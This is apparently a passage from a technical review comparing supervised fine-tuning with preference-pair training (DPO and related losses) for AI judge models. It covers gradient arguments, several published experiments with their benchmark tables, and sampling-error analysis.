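The cancellation can still help in a real model, where the same parameters produce both the template and the verdict. Optimisers for language models commonly rescale their updates, so a small update that goes entirely towards the verdict can change it more than a large one that goes mostly towards the template. But the benefit depends on how much the template and the verdict compete, which we can't determine from the cancellation alone.

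### The probability of incorrect judgments during SFT

Ye and colleagues also cite informal evidence that SFT can make incorrect outputs more likely than correct ones. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) published an early example in *ORPO*. They trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred replies from a set of chatbot conversations, and tracked the probability it gave to the rejected replies. Both kinds of reply became more likely during training, and the rejected ones sometimes had the higher probability.

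Hong and colleagues blamed the lack of a penalty in the SFT loss, whose formula contains only the probability of the target token, and designed a loss that adds one. They describe the formula accurately, but its gradient does lower the probabilities of the alternatives, because the softmax probabilities must add up to 1. *SRFT* (2025), a paper on training models to solve maths problems, describes SFT as raising the probabilities of the target tokens and lowering those of every other token in the vocabulary.

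The toy judge suggests a better explanation for the rise. OPT-350M had been trained on general text, so it had a lot to learn about how chatbots write. The preferred and rejected replies shared that style, and learning it could easily outweigh the downward push on the particular words of the rejected replies.

Ren and Sutherland followed similar training for longer and tracked more kinds of text. They fine-tuned several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred replies, and measured the probabilities of various texts for 500 of the prompts after every 25 updates. These were the main patterns:

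| Text whose probability they measured | Change during SFT |
|---|---|
| The preferred reply | Rose throughout |
| The rejected reply to the same prompt | Rose slightly, then fell |
| A paraphrase of the preferred reply | Rose slightly, then fell |
| The preferred reply with its words shuffled | Fell throughout |
| The preferred reply to a different training prompt | Rose throughout, but more slowly |

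Ren and Sutherland explain the table with two opposing effects. Training on one text raises the probability of similar texts, by an amount that depends on how similar the model's internal computations for the two texts are. But all the probabilities must add up to 1, so training also pushes down the probability of every other text. The upward effect is stronger early in training. As the model learns the preferred reply, $1 - \pi_t$ shrinks, the upward effect weakens, and the rejected reply's probability starts to fall. Shuffled words have too little in common with normal English to benefit from the upward effect at any stage. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) applies the same explanation to models that write programs.

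The probability of the rejected reply rises and then falls, as that of the wrong judgment does in the toy example. Hong and colleagues may have seen only the rise. If so, their results are compatible with the later ones, though the two groups used different models and settings.

The last row of the table is more worrying for judges, because it shows that a reply to one prompt became more likely as a reply to a different prompt, where it would make no sense. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a cause of hallucination. The equivalent in a judge would be learning to write "answer 1 has logical errors" for one question and then writing it for another, where answer 1 is flawless. But Ren and Sutherland measured chatbot replies and didn't test whether a judge does this.

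Only one of these reports concerns judges. In *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator*, Andrei (2024) describes experiments at Atla, a company that builds AI evaluators. Atla trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT, with DPO, and with RPO, a loss that combines the two. SFT made both accurate and inaccurate judgments more likely, while RPO made accurate judgments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely.

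Andrei thinks this is why an earlier 70-billion-parameter judge overfitted under SFT. The toy judge shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because both probabilities can rise while a judge improves, provided that the probability of accurate judgments rises faster. Improvement depends on the gap between the two log-probabilities, but Andrei's explanation relies only on whether each one rises or falls. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the experiment.

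The larger judge's behaviour gave Atla better evidence of overfitting. The judge's critiques closely resembled its training data, and it did worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar tasks. One would expect both results if the judge had learnt the template better than the task, whether its probabilities had risen or fallen.

### What SFT could learn without limits

In the toy example, problems arose only when training stopped early or the questions were new. This points to the main objection to the argument for pairs, which is that with enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT on correct judgments would teach the judge to reach the right verdict every time.

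To see why, suppose a developer samples judgments from a starting model $\pi_0$ and keeps only the correct ones. The kept judgments follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{P_0(\text{correct} \mid x)}$$

where $P_0(\text{correct} \mid x)$ is the starting model's chance of being correct on that input. This is the starting model conditioned on being correct. The average SFT loss on the kept judgments of an input is

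$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy of $q$, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from $q$ and is zero only when the two are the same. So if the data cover every question and the model can represent any distribution, minimising the loss makes the model identical to $q$, which never gives a wrong verdict.

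Suppose that on the soldiers problem, the starting model reaches the right verdict with sound reasons 20% of the time, reaches it with bad reasons 30% of the time, and is wrong the other 50%. In the limit, SFT turns these into 40%, 60% and 0%. The judge is then always right, even though it has never seen an incorrect judgment, but 60% of its right verdicts still come with bad reasons, the same proportion as before training.

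The same $q$ is also a perfect solution for DPO. It gives the rejected judgments no probability, so the margin is infinite and the loss is zero. But the loss is also zero for a model that never writes the rejected judgments and writes the preferred ones 1% of the time, whatever it writes the other 99%. DPO's loss constrains the model less than SFT's does, which allows likelihood displacement, where even the preferred judgments become less likely.

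The first three steps of the argument still largely hold despite the objection: correct and incorrect judgments share most of their wording, SFT rewards that shared wording, and training on pairs roughly cancels the reward. But these steps don't show that imitation can't teach a judge to tell answers apart. SFT already makes the wrong verdict less likely, and with unlimited training it would reduce that verdict's probability to zero. Any real advantage of pairs must therefore come from their effect when training is finite, or from how well the judge handles questions it hasn't seen.

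### Finite training and new questions

Real SFT probably stays far from its limit. Li, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that the standard SFT loss is classically optimal for a model trained from scratch. A pretrained model is in a different position, because it already knows things relevant to the task and its new training examples can be long and noisy. Judgments are long because they contain rationales, and noisy because the filter lets through lucky guesses.

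Training for longer may not close the gap either. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) examined interactions, the effects that combinations of input words have on a model's output, in several language models during SFT. In a very short first stage, the models mainly discarded noise-like interactions. They then learnt many overfitted ones, and they rarely learnt reliable new ones at any stage. If judges behave the same way, a developer can't simply train for the equivalent of 18 units, because the judge would start to memorise its examples well before then.

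SFT may also change a lot of wording that has no bearing on the answer. *SRFT* found that reinforcement learning left most of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B's token probabilities almost unchanged, while SFT changed them much more. That result is consistent with this possibility, but the comparison was with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and a large change in wording isn't harmful in itself.

It is harder to explain why training on pairs should help with new questions. In the toy example, DPO would memorise the 20 verdicts just as SFT does. Cancelling the template doesn't make the judge learn a general rule, such as checking each step of a calculation, instead of memorising which answer won.

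Pairs do add the text of mistakes, which correct judgments lack. Suppose the judge has started to write, wrongly, that answer 2 to the soldiers problem contains an error. A correct judgment would not normally contain that claim, so SFT gives the judge little direct training on how to continue from there. A rejected judgment may well contain it. DPO would then make the rest of the mistaken argument less likely, though it wouldn't show the judge how to recover. SFT does act on the mistake earlier, by making the first wrong word less likely. Whether the extra text helps would depend on how often judges make the same kinds of mistake on different questions.

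The argument about wording also makes a prediction. A judge that gives only a verdict has no shared wording to cancel, so pairs should lose their advantage. If such a judge always writes one of two verdict tokens, its losses are

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(d) \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta(d - d_{\text{ref}}))$$

where $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of $d$ in the reference model. With $\beta$ = 1 and a reference model that is evenly split, the two are identical, so the rejected verdict adds nothing.

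Some published results fit this prediction. Wang and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter judges trained with SFT to give verdicts without rationales. On average over seven pairwise benchmarks, Skywork-Critic scored 77.5% and OffsetBias 76.7%. Con-J, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on contrastive pairs of full judgments, scored 75.5%, and Wang and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 80.9%. The judges were trained on different data, and Con-J also started from a different model, so we can't tell from these scores which training method is better. They do show that SFT can produce a competitive pairwise judge when it only has to learn the verdict.

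Ye and colleagues' own results are less clear. They trained a version of Con-J on pairs of bare verdicts, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the version with rationales. If long rationales had badly diluted the training signal, removing them should have helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that rationales added little because the answers in their data often already contain the reasoning. The rationales may also have improved the judge's reasoning but diluted its training, with the two effects about cancelling out. Testing the prediction properly would require training four judges on the same questions, using SFT and DPO, each with and without rationales, and checking whether the advantage of pairs shrinks without rationales.

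## Experiments that compare the two methods directly

Five published experiments make the matched comparison described earlier, or something close to it, using models from 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The advantage of training on pairs ranges from zero to about 21 percentage points. It is largest where a general chat model learns to compare two answers, and small where the judge rates one answer at a time. In the one experiment that started with an existing judge model, training on correct judgments alone (SFT) made the judge worse, and training on pairs (DPO) hardly changed it.

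In most of these experiments, the loss for the judge trained on pairs also included an SFT term, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT plus DPO.

### Turning a general model into a pairwise judge

Con-J shows the largest gap. Ye and colleagues trained a second judge from the same model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using only the correct judgments that the model had written. They also trained scalar reward models on the same human preferences. These are the accuracies in per cent on questions kept out of training:

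| | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Full Con-J method | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

The full method gives the SFT term a weight of one millionth, so it is almost pure DPO. It beat SFT by 17.8 points on creative writing, 20.8 on maths and 6.6 on code.

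The scalar reward model shows how much a model of this size could learn from the labels. It gained 15.8, 21.4 and 7.7 points over the untrained model, while SFT gained 1.0, 0.8 and 1.8. If SFT had matched the scalar model, Con-J would have beaten it by only 3.0, 0.2 and 0.7 points. The gap between Con-J and SFT is therefore mostly due to SFT's small gains, which any explanation of the result has to account for.

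The argument about shared wording doesn't obviously do so, because it has the least force when a model writes its own training judgments. Take one question, and let $P$ be the model's probability of judging it correctly, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all the correct judgments $y$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the average gradient over correct judgments sampled from the model is

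$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P}$$

The average over incorrect judgments is $-\nabla_\theta P/(1-P)$. DPO subtracts this from the average over correct judgments, which gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P} + \frac{\nabla_\theta P}{1-P} = \frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P(1-P)}$$

Both results are multiples of $\nabla_\theta P$, so at the first step SFT and DPO both move the parameters in the direction that makes a correct verdict more likely, and their effects on the wording average out. When $P$ is 0.634, the untrained model's accuracy on maths, and $\beta$ is 0.1, SFT's gradient is about seven times as large as DPO's.

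This result holds only at the start of training, on average over many samples, and for judgments the model wrote in response to the ordinary prompt. Con-J's hinted judgments don't meet the last condition, so SFT on them also teaches the model to write as if it had already been given the answer. If hinted judgments made up most of the maths data, as the size of the training set suggests, they may have made SFT less effective than ordinary samples would have.

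A badly chosen learning rate could also explain the SFT judge's poor result. Ye and colleagues report a single learning rate for Con-J, which is typical for DPO but low for SFT, and they don't report a separate one for the SFT judge.

Ye and colleagues report only test accuracy. Accuracy on the training questions would help to show whether their SFT judge learnt too little or memorised its training verdicts. The toy judge from earlier scored near 50% on new questions in both cases. A score of 64% on the training questions would mean the SFT judge had learnt too little, and a score of 95% would mean it had memorised the verdicts.

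### A teacher's judgments and a larger dataset

SFR-Judge-8B shows a similar pattern with a different source of judgments. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family wrote the judgments. The scores are averages over seven pairwise benchmarks, two classification benchmarks and four benchmarks of single ratings:

| | Pairwise accuracy | Classification accuracy | Correlation with reference ratings |
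|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| Pairs, without the verdict-only ones | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Full method | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

On pairwise comparison, SFT gained 1.9 points and the full method 9.6. On classification, the gains were 0.4 and 3.0.

The 7.7-point pairwise gap between SFT and the full method may overstate how much the rejected judgments helped. The paper's main text doesn't say whether the SFT judge also trained on verdicts without rationales. If it trained only on judgments with rationales, the closest comparison is with the judge trained without verdict-only pairs, which beat the SFT judge by 3.1 points. The other 4.6 points would then come from training on verdicts alone, which SFT could also have included.

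SFT can bring a model of this kind above 73.2%. Skywork-Critic, which also builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, reached 77.5% on the same benchmarks through SFT on other data.

### SFT first, then pairs

Developers can use both methods. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used them in sequence to train RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter judge, and divided the questions between the two stages by difficulty.

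GPT-4o first judged every pair of answers in both orders. If it chose the correct answer both times, its judgment went into the SFT data. The remaining questions, where GPT-4o chose wrongly or its choice changed with the order, went to DPO. For each of these, the SFT-trained judge wrote six judgments, and a program paired the ones that reached the right verdict with the ones that reached the wrong verdict. Each stage used about 20,000 examples.

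Yu and colleagues then tested the stages separately on RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs. They used Qwen2.5-32B Base, which has only learnt to continue text, and Qwen2.5-32B Instruct, which its developers trained further to follow instructions.

| | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Instruct, no further training | 87.0 |
| Base + SFT | 87.7 |
| Instruct + DPO | 91.8 |
| Base + SFT + DPO | 92.7 |

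This table doesn't show that SFT adds 0.7 points and DPO adds 4.8, because the two judges started from different models and Yu and colleagues didn't report a score for Base on its own. A raw language model is usually a poor judge, so SFT may have improved Base a great deal by bringing it level with Instruct.

The effect of the DPO stage is clearer, because each judge has a score from before and after it. DPO added 4.8 points to Instruct and 5.0 to the SFT judge. Similar gains from two different starting points suggest that this stage reliably raises RewardBench scores. But the rejected judgments may not be responsible, because the DPO stage also introduced harder questions and new correct judgments. A comparison with a judge that continued SFT on those same correct judgments would have isolated the effect of the rejected ones.

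Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of data, training judges on up to 20,000 SFT examples and up to 40,000 pairs. Scores generally rose with both, but doubling the pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 made little difference.

They interpret SFT as teaching the form of a judgment and DPO as teaching accuracy, and illustrate this with a maths problem from RewardBench. The SFT judge and RISE-Judge both analysed the two solutions step by step, but only RISE-Judge found the mistake and chose the right solution. This is what Ye and colleagues' argument about imitation would predict. However, it is a single example, and the SFT judge scores 87.7 on the benchmark, so it must have learnt, or kept, much more than the form.

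### Rating one answer at a time

Training on pairs of judgments has a much smaller advantage on single ratings than on pairwise comparison. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, SFT alone raised the correlation with reference ratings from 0.55 to 0.66, and the full method raised it to 0.68. SFT alone therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement on single ratings, compared with about 20% on pairwise comparison.

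One reason may be that Wang and colleagues include near misses as well as large errors among the rejected judgments. Training the judge to prefer a correct score of 4 over an incorrect 5 removes only a small error, which hardly affects a correlation, whereas every wrong verdict in a pairwise comparison counts as a full error.

A judge may also learn more from correct ratings than from correct pairwise verdicts. To rate well, it must learn what each score from 1 to 5 means in a rubric, and correct examples show this directly. These explanations are guesses, since Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the difference.

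Atla's three judges all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Andrei reports that their average correlation on ratings was 0.43 with either SFT or DPO, and 0.49 with RPO, the combined loss.

It isn't entirely clear what the combined loss was, because Andrei describes two different algorithms in the same post. He expands RPO as "relative preference optimization" and first describes it as a method that also learns from unpaired examples and from related but different prompts. Later he describes it as a compound loss that essentially incorporates SFT and DPO, which would make it similar to the losses that Ye, Wang and their colleagues used.

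The best method also varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Best of the three judges | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceCollection | DPO | 98.89% |
| RewardBench | RPO | 81.96% |
| UltraFeedback, without rationales | RPO | 0.57 |

Andrei's text gives only the winner's score for each benchmark, so the margins are unknown. On a fourth benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, which differed from the training data, RPO did better than SFT but slightly worse than the untrained model.

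Andrei sums up the results as "RPO > DPO > SFT", with question marks. The averages support ranking RPO first, but not ranking DPO above SFT. The post gives no sample sizes or error estimates, and the training data isn't public, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the other four.

### Further training of an existing judge

The main counterexample to the large gains comes from Xu and colleagues, who started with an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B. It had already been trained on about 900,000 examples, by Yu and colleagues' count. Xu and colleagues compared SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning to improve how it judged answers to reasoning problems.

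Xu and colleagues built a training set of about 10,000 pairs of answers to problems in mathematics and logical reading, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then judged each pair 20 times. They trained the DPO judge on pairs of one correct and one incorrect judgment, and the SFT judge on only the correct judgments from the same pairs. If all 20 judgments agreed, they trained on the verdict without the rationale so that they could still use the question. Both judges went through the data once.

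This is the best matched of the five experiments, because both methods clearly had the same starting model, questions and correct judgments. But the learning rate was 20 times higher for SFT.

The reinforcement learning judges were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of judgments for each input, and each judgment is rewarded for a correct verdict and the right format. Training then makes the better judgments more likely and the worse ones less likely. Xu and colleagues' variant, EIS-GRPO, also compares judgments across the two orders of the same answers, to teach the judge that order doesn't matter.

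They tested the judges on JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of answers, and on their new ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483. "Accuracy" in this table means consistent accuracy, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | JudgeBench accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.14 | 37.69 | 68.86 | 68.58 |
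| SFT | 42.86 | 32.97 | 62.86 | 57.11 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 46.57 | 38.84 | 68.29 | 69.66 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.00 | 41.34 | 73.43 | 75.52 |
| GRPO, both orders, groups of 16 | 51.14 | 38.84 | 76.00 | 71.61 |
| GRPO, both orders, groups of 32 | 51.71 | 42.01 | 77.71 | 77.95 |
| EIS-GRPO, comparing only across orders | 49.14 | 37.96 | 69.43 | 68.58 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.86 | 45.04 | 81.14 | 80.51 |

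SFT lowered both accuracies, while DPO lowered one and slightly raised the other. GRPO on the same questions generally improved the judge, so the questions and labels were good enough to learn from. The problem must be the teacher's judgments or how SFT and DPO used them.

#### Sampling error

Some of these differences could be chance. If a judge has a true accuracy of $p$ on questions of this kind, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

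$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The starting judge's score has a standard error of 2.7 points on JudgeBench and 1.3 on ReasoningJudgeBench. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for its JudgeBench score of 49.1%, the interval runs from about 44% to 54%.

The standard error of a difference between two judges is larger. If their errors were independent, it would be about 3.8 points on JudgeBench and 1.8 on ReasoningJudgeBench:

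| | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT minus starting judge | −6.3 ± 3.8 | −4.7 ± 1.8 |
| DPO minus starting judge | −2.6 ± 3.8 | +1.1 ± 1.8 |
| DPO minus SFT | +3.7 ± 3.8 | +5.9 ± 1.8 |

These standard errors are probably too large, because the judges were all trained from one model and tested on the same pairs, so they will tend to be right and wrong on the same ones. If exactly one of two judges is right on $d$ of the $n$ pairs, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d}/n$. Xu and colleagues don't report $d$, but even if it were only a tenth of the pairs, the standard errors would be 1.7 and 0.8 points, and the changes under DPO would still be within two standard errors.

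There is therefore fairly strong evidence that SFT made the judge worse and that SFT did worse than DPO. There is no good evidence that DPO made the judge better or worse. Across both benchmarks combined, the starting judge was right on 731 of 1,833 pairs, the DPO judge on 739 and the SFT judge on 639.

These calculations account only for chance in which test questions were chosen. Training is also partly random, so a second run of each method might have given different scores.

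#### Accuracy or consistency

The SFT judge's low scores have a more specific cause than poor judgment in general. Let $a$ be a judge's ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, and $c$ its consistency. Since a judge that changes its choice is right in exactly one order,

$$\text{consistent accuracy} = a - \frac{1-c}{2}$$

A judge can therefore lose consistent accuracy by becoming less accurate or by becoming less consistent. If we assume that every output contained a verdict, we can work out $a$ from the published figures:

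| | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 64.7% | 53.4% |
| SFT | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 62.4% | 54.0% |
| EIS-GRPO | 66.3% | 54.8% |

On ReasoningJudgeBench, SFT has slightly higher ordinary accuracy than DPO or the starting judge, though the differences are within sampling error. SFT scores 5.9 points lower than DPO in consistent accuracy, entirely because it changes its choice more often, on 42.9% of the pairs compared with 30.3% for DPO. On JudgeBench, SFT scores 3.7 points lower than DPO, and its lower consistency accounts for 2.7 of those points.

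Most of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from consistency. EIS-GRPO raised consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench by 7.4 points, of which about 6 came from consistency and 1.4 from ordinary accuracy.

How much this matters depends on how people use the judge. If they ran it once per pair, the SFT and DPO judges would make about the same number of mistakes. If they ran it on both orders of each pair and discarded the pairs on which it changed its choice, the two judges would be about equally accurate on the rest. Each would be right on 68.2% of the pairs it judged consistently on JudgeBench, and on ReasoningJudgeBench the SFT judge would be right on 57.7% and the DPO judge on 55.8%. But the SFT judge would leave fewer usable verdicts.

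In this experiment, SFT made CompassJudger-7B more sensitive to the order of the answers, but DPO didn't. The results give little evidence that either method changed the judge's ability to recognise the better answer.

#### The teacher

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why neither method helped. The teacher's judgments were unlike the text that CompassJudger-7B would write itself, so training on them made the model worse at what it already did well. They also think that a student can't become a better judge than its teacher.

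Their own benchmark suggests that this teacher was a poor choice. These are the consistent accuracies on the four parts of ReasoningJudgeBench, in per cent:

| | Multi-step | Maths | Everyday | Specialist knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 48.7 | 38.1 | 28.9 | 30.7 | 38.8 |
| Student (CompassJudger-7B) | 35.0 | 50.4 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 37.8 |

The teacher was ten times larger than the student but scored only one point higher overall. It scored 12 points lower on maths, one of the two subjects in the training set. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the student could learn much more from the same teacher because the student was an untrained model from the same family, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores only 24.3% on ReasoningJudgeBench.

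However, the teacher's accuracy can't be a strict upper bound on the student's here, because Xu and colleagues kept only judgments that matched the label. As the earlier calculation of SFT's limit showed, a student that imitated such data perfectly would never be wrong on the training questions. A weak teacher's reasoning can still harm the student, since more of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

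### The choice of benchmark

Training on pairs greatly improved RISE-Judge's score on RewardBench but did not improve CompassJudger-7B's score on JudgeBench. The choice of benchmark may explain part of this difference. Xu and colleagues also tested RISE-Judge, so it can be compared with CompassJudger on both kinds of test. RISE-Judge was trained with SFT followed by DPO on 40,000 to 73,000 examples, and CompassJudger was trained with SFT on far more.

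| | RewardBench | PPE | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-7B | 88.2 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 34.7 |
| CompassJudger-7B | 83.2 | 44.0 | 49.1 | 37.8 |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 92.7 | 52.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| CompassJudger-32B | 85.2 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 46.5 |

The RewardBench scores come from Yu and colleagues' paper, and the others are consistent accuracies from Xu and colleagues. PPE is a set of maths, code and science problems with answers from weaker models, while the answers in the last two benchmarks come mainly from GPT-4o.

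The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge leads CompassJudger by 7.5 points on RewardBench but trails it by 7.7 on JudgeBench. The smaller RISE-Judge also leads on RewardBench and trails on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gaps also depend on the prompt. Xu and colleagues' prompt raised the smaller CompassJudger's JudgeBench score from 45.7% to 49.1% and lowered the larger one's from 59.1% to 54.6%. With CompassJudger's original prompt, the two smaller judges would be almost level on JudgeBench, but the larger RISE-Judge would be further behind.

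The reversal shows that a judge can lead by a wide margin on RewardBench without being better at telling a strong model's right answers from its wrong ones. A gain from pairs that appears only on RewardBench may therefore not extend to harder problems. Training on pairs may not have caused the reversal, because these judges also differ in their training data.

### The results side by side

Three of the five experiments come from papers that propose training on pairs and use SFT as a baseline. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its baselines. Xu and colleagues had no such reason to favour DPO over SFT, since both were baselines for their reinforcement learning method. If anything, they might have wanted DPO to do well, because four of the paper's five authors had also worked on SFR-Judge.

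The table lists the published scores, which are percentages except for the correlations and RewardBench averages. "Pairs" means DPO with an SFT term unless otherwise noted.

| Experiment and starting model | Who wrote the judgments | Same questions for both methods? | Test | Start | SFT | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | The model itself | Yes | Creative writing | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.4 |
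| | | | Maths | 63.4 | 64.2 | 85.0 |
| | | | Code | 61.7 | 63.5 | 70.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Main text doesn't say | Pairwise | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| | | | Classification | 82.4 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| | | | Ratings (correlation) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Andrei, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not stated | Apparently | Ratings (correlation) | Not stated | 0.43 | 0.43 (DPO alone), 0.49 (RPO) |
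| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o for SFT, the SFT judge for pairs | No | RewardBench | 87.0 (Instruct) | 87.7 (from Base) | 91.8 (from Instruct), 92.7 (after SFT) |
| Xu and colleagues, CompassJudger-7B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Yes | JudgeBench | 49.1 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| | | | ReasoningJudgeBench | 37.7 | 33.0 | 38.8 |

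## Whether the rejected judgments cause the gain

When a judge trained on pairs beats one trained on correct judgments alone, the gain may have causes other than the rejected judgments. The two judges may also differ in which questions and whose judgments they trained on, how much training changed them, and how good they were before training. Neither the rejected judgments nor any one of these differences explains every published result, and some very good judges never trained on rejected judgments.

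### Judges trained on correct judgments alone

The largest example is FARE, a family of judges from Salesforce. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, collected 2.5 million training inputs for five tasks, about a third of them pairwise comparisons. They then repeated three steps:

1. The current judge writes four judgments of each input in a new batch.
2. A program checks the verdicts against the label, keeps one correct judgment at random and discards the rest. Inputs with no correct judgment drop out.
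3. The judge trains on the kept judgments with SFT, and the updated judge handles the next batch.

They also deleted the rationale from 40% of the kept judgments for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 60% for the 20-billion-parameter judge, so that more of the training signal came from the verdict. The table compares each judge with the model it started from. The last two columns show results on a test of when an AI system should call a tool and a test of finding the wrong step in a maths solution.

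| | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model of FARE-8B | 48.29 | 40.59 | 59.67 | 38.3 |
| FARE-8B | 55.71 | 51.05 | 80.33 | 63.5 |
| Starting model of FARE-20B (gpt-oss-20B) | 59.43 | 50.51 | 61.33 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.29 | 57.05 | 76.67 | 84.4 |

The first three columns are consistent accuracies. On ReasoningJudgeBench, where SFT had cost CompassJudger-7B almost 5 points, it gave FARE-8B more than 10.

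That gain is partly due to a weak starting point. FARE-8B began as a raw language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and had one short round of SFT on a larger model's judgments. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 43.56 on ReasoningJudgeBench without judge training, and measured against that score, the gain is only 7.5 points. The instruction-tuned version also scores slightly higher than FARE-8B on two other pairwise benchmarks.

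*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier method of the same kind. According to Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, a fixed model answers fewer than 25,000 questions, a program pairs good answers with bad ones, and the judge trains with SFT on its own correct judgments of those pairs. Each round restarts from the original model. The judge reads the bad answers as input but does not train on rejected judgments.

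The resulting 70-billion-parameter judge scored 48.6% on JudgeBench when Xu and colleagues tested it for *J4R*, about the same as the much smaller CompassJudger-7B. A successor, EvalPlanner, adds DPO and scored 56.6%. But EvalPlanner also trains the judge to plan its evaluation before carrying it out, so we can't credit DPO with the 8-point difference.

FARE shows that a judge can improve a great deal without rejected judgments. They might still add to the gain, but nobody has published a version of FARE trained on pairs. FARE's result also makes it harder to explain why Con-J's SFT baseline, which was also trained on its own model's correct judgments, gained only 0.8 points on maths. FARE had about 50 times as many inputs, sampled new judgments as the judge improved, included bare verdicts and used no hints. Any of these could account for the difference.

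### Making up for rejected judgments with volume

In theory, more correct judgments should be able to substitute for the contrast with incorrect ones. When a model trains on its own judgments, SFT and DPO initially move its parameters in the same average direction, as calculated earlier. But the wording of each judgment also shifts the parameters randomly, and a finite training set doesn't fully average out these shifts.

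Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P = \sigma(d)$, and that the wording is independent of the verdict and adds noise of typical size $v$. A correct judgment pushes $d$ up by $1-P$. In a pair, the incorrect judgment contributes a further push of $P$, because making the wrong verdict less likely also raises $d$. The two pushes add up to 1, but the pair carries the noise of two wordings, which is $\sqrt{2}\,v$ if they are independent. The ratios of signal to noise are therefore

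$$\text{SFT: } \frac{1-P}{v} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,v}$$

DPO also multiplies its whole update by a constant, which doesn't affect the ratio. Averaging over $n$ correct judgments divides the SFT noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the number of correct judgments that matches one pair is

$$n = \frac{1}{2(1-P)^2}$$

A pair is worth 2 correct judgments for a judge at 50% accuracy, 3.7 at 63.4% (the untrained Con-J model on maths), 12.5 at 80% and 50 at 90%. At 50%, the incorrect judgment in a pair is therefore worth no more than a correct one. As the judge improves, its mistakes become rarer and each one carries more information.

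The calculation is crude because it describes only the start of training and assumes that wording is independent of the verdict, which isn't true of real judgments. But it implies that rejected judgments help by reducing noise, and that a developer with enough correct judgments can do without them. FARE's success with millions of inputs fits this. So does Con-J's advantage over SFT on a much smaller dataset, although only 3.7 times as much data hardly seems enough to turn a gain of 21.6 points into one of 0.8.

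### Which questions supply the pairs

Without hints or other workarounds, questions that the judge always gets right yield no pairs, so SFT can train on them but DPO can't.

The judge learns little about verdicts from SFT on those questions. At $P = 0.95$, a correct judgment pushes $d$ by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 on a question where the judge is evenly split, but adds just as much noise. By the same reasoning as before, 100 judgments of the easy question would provide only as much information as one judgment of the hard one. So a DPO judge might do better simply because its data contain fewer easy questions, and SFT on the same questions might do as well.

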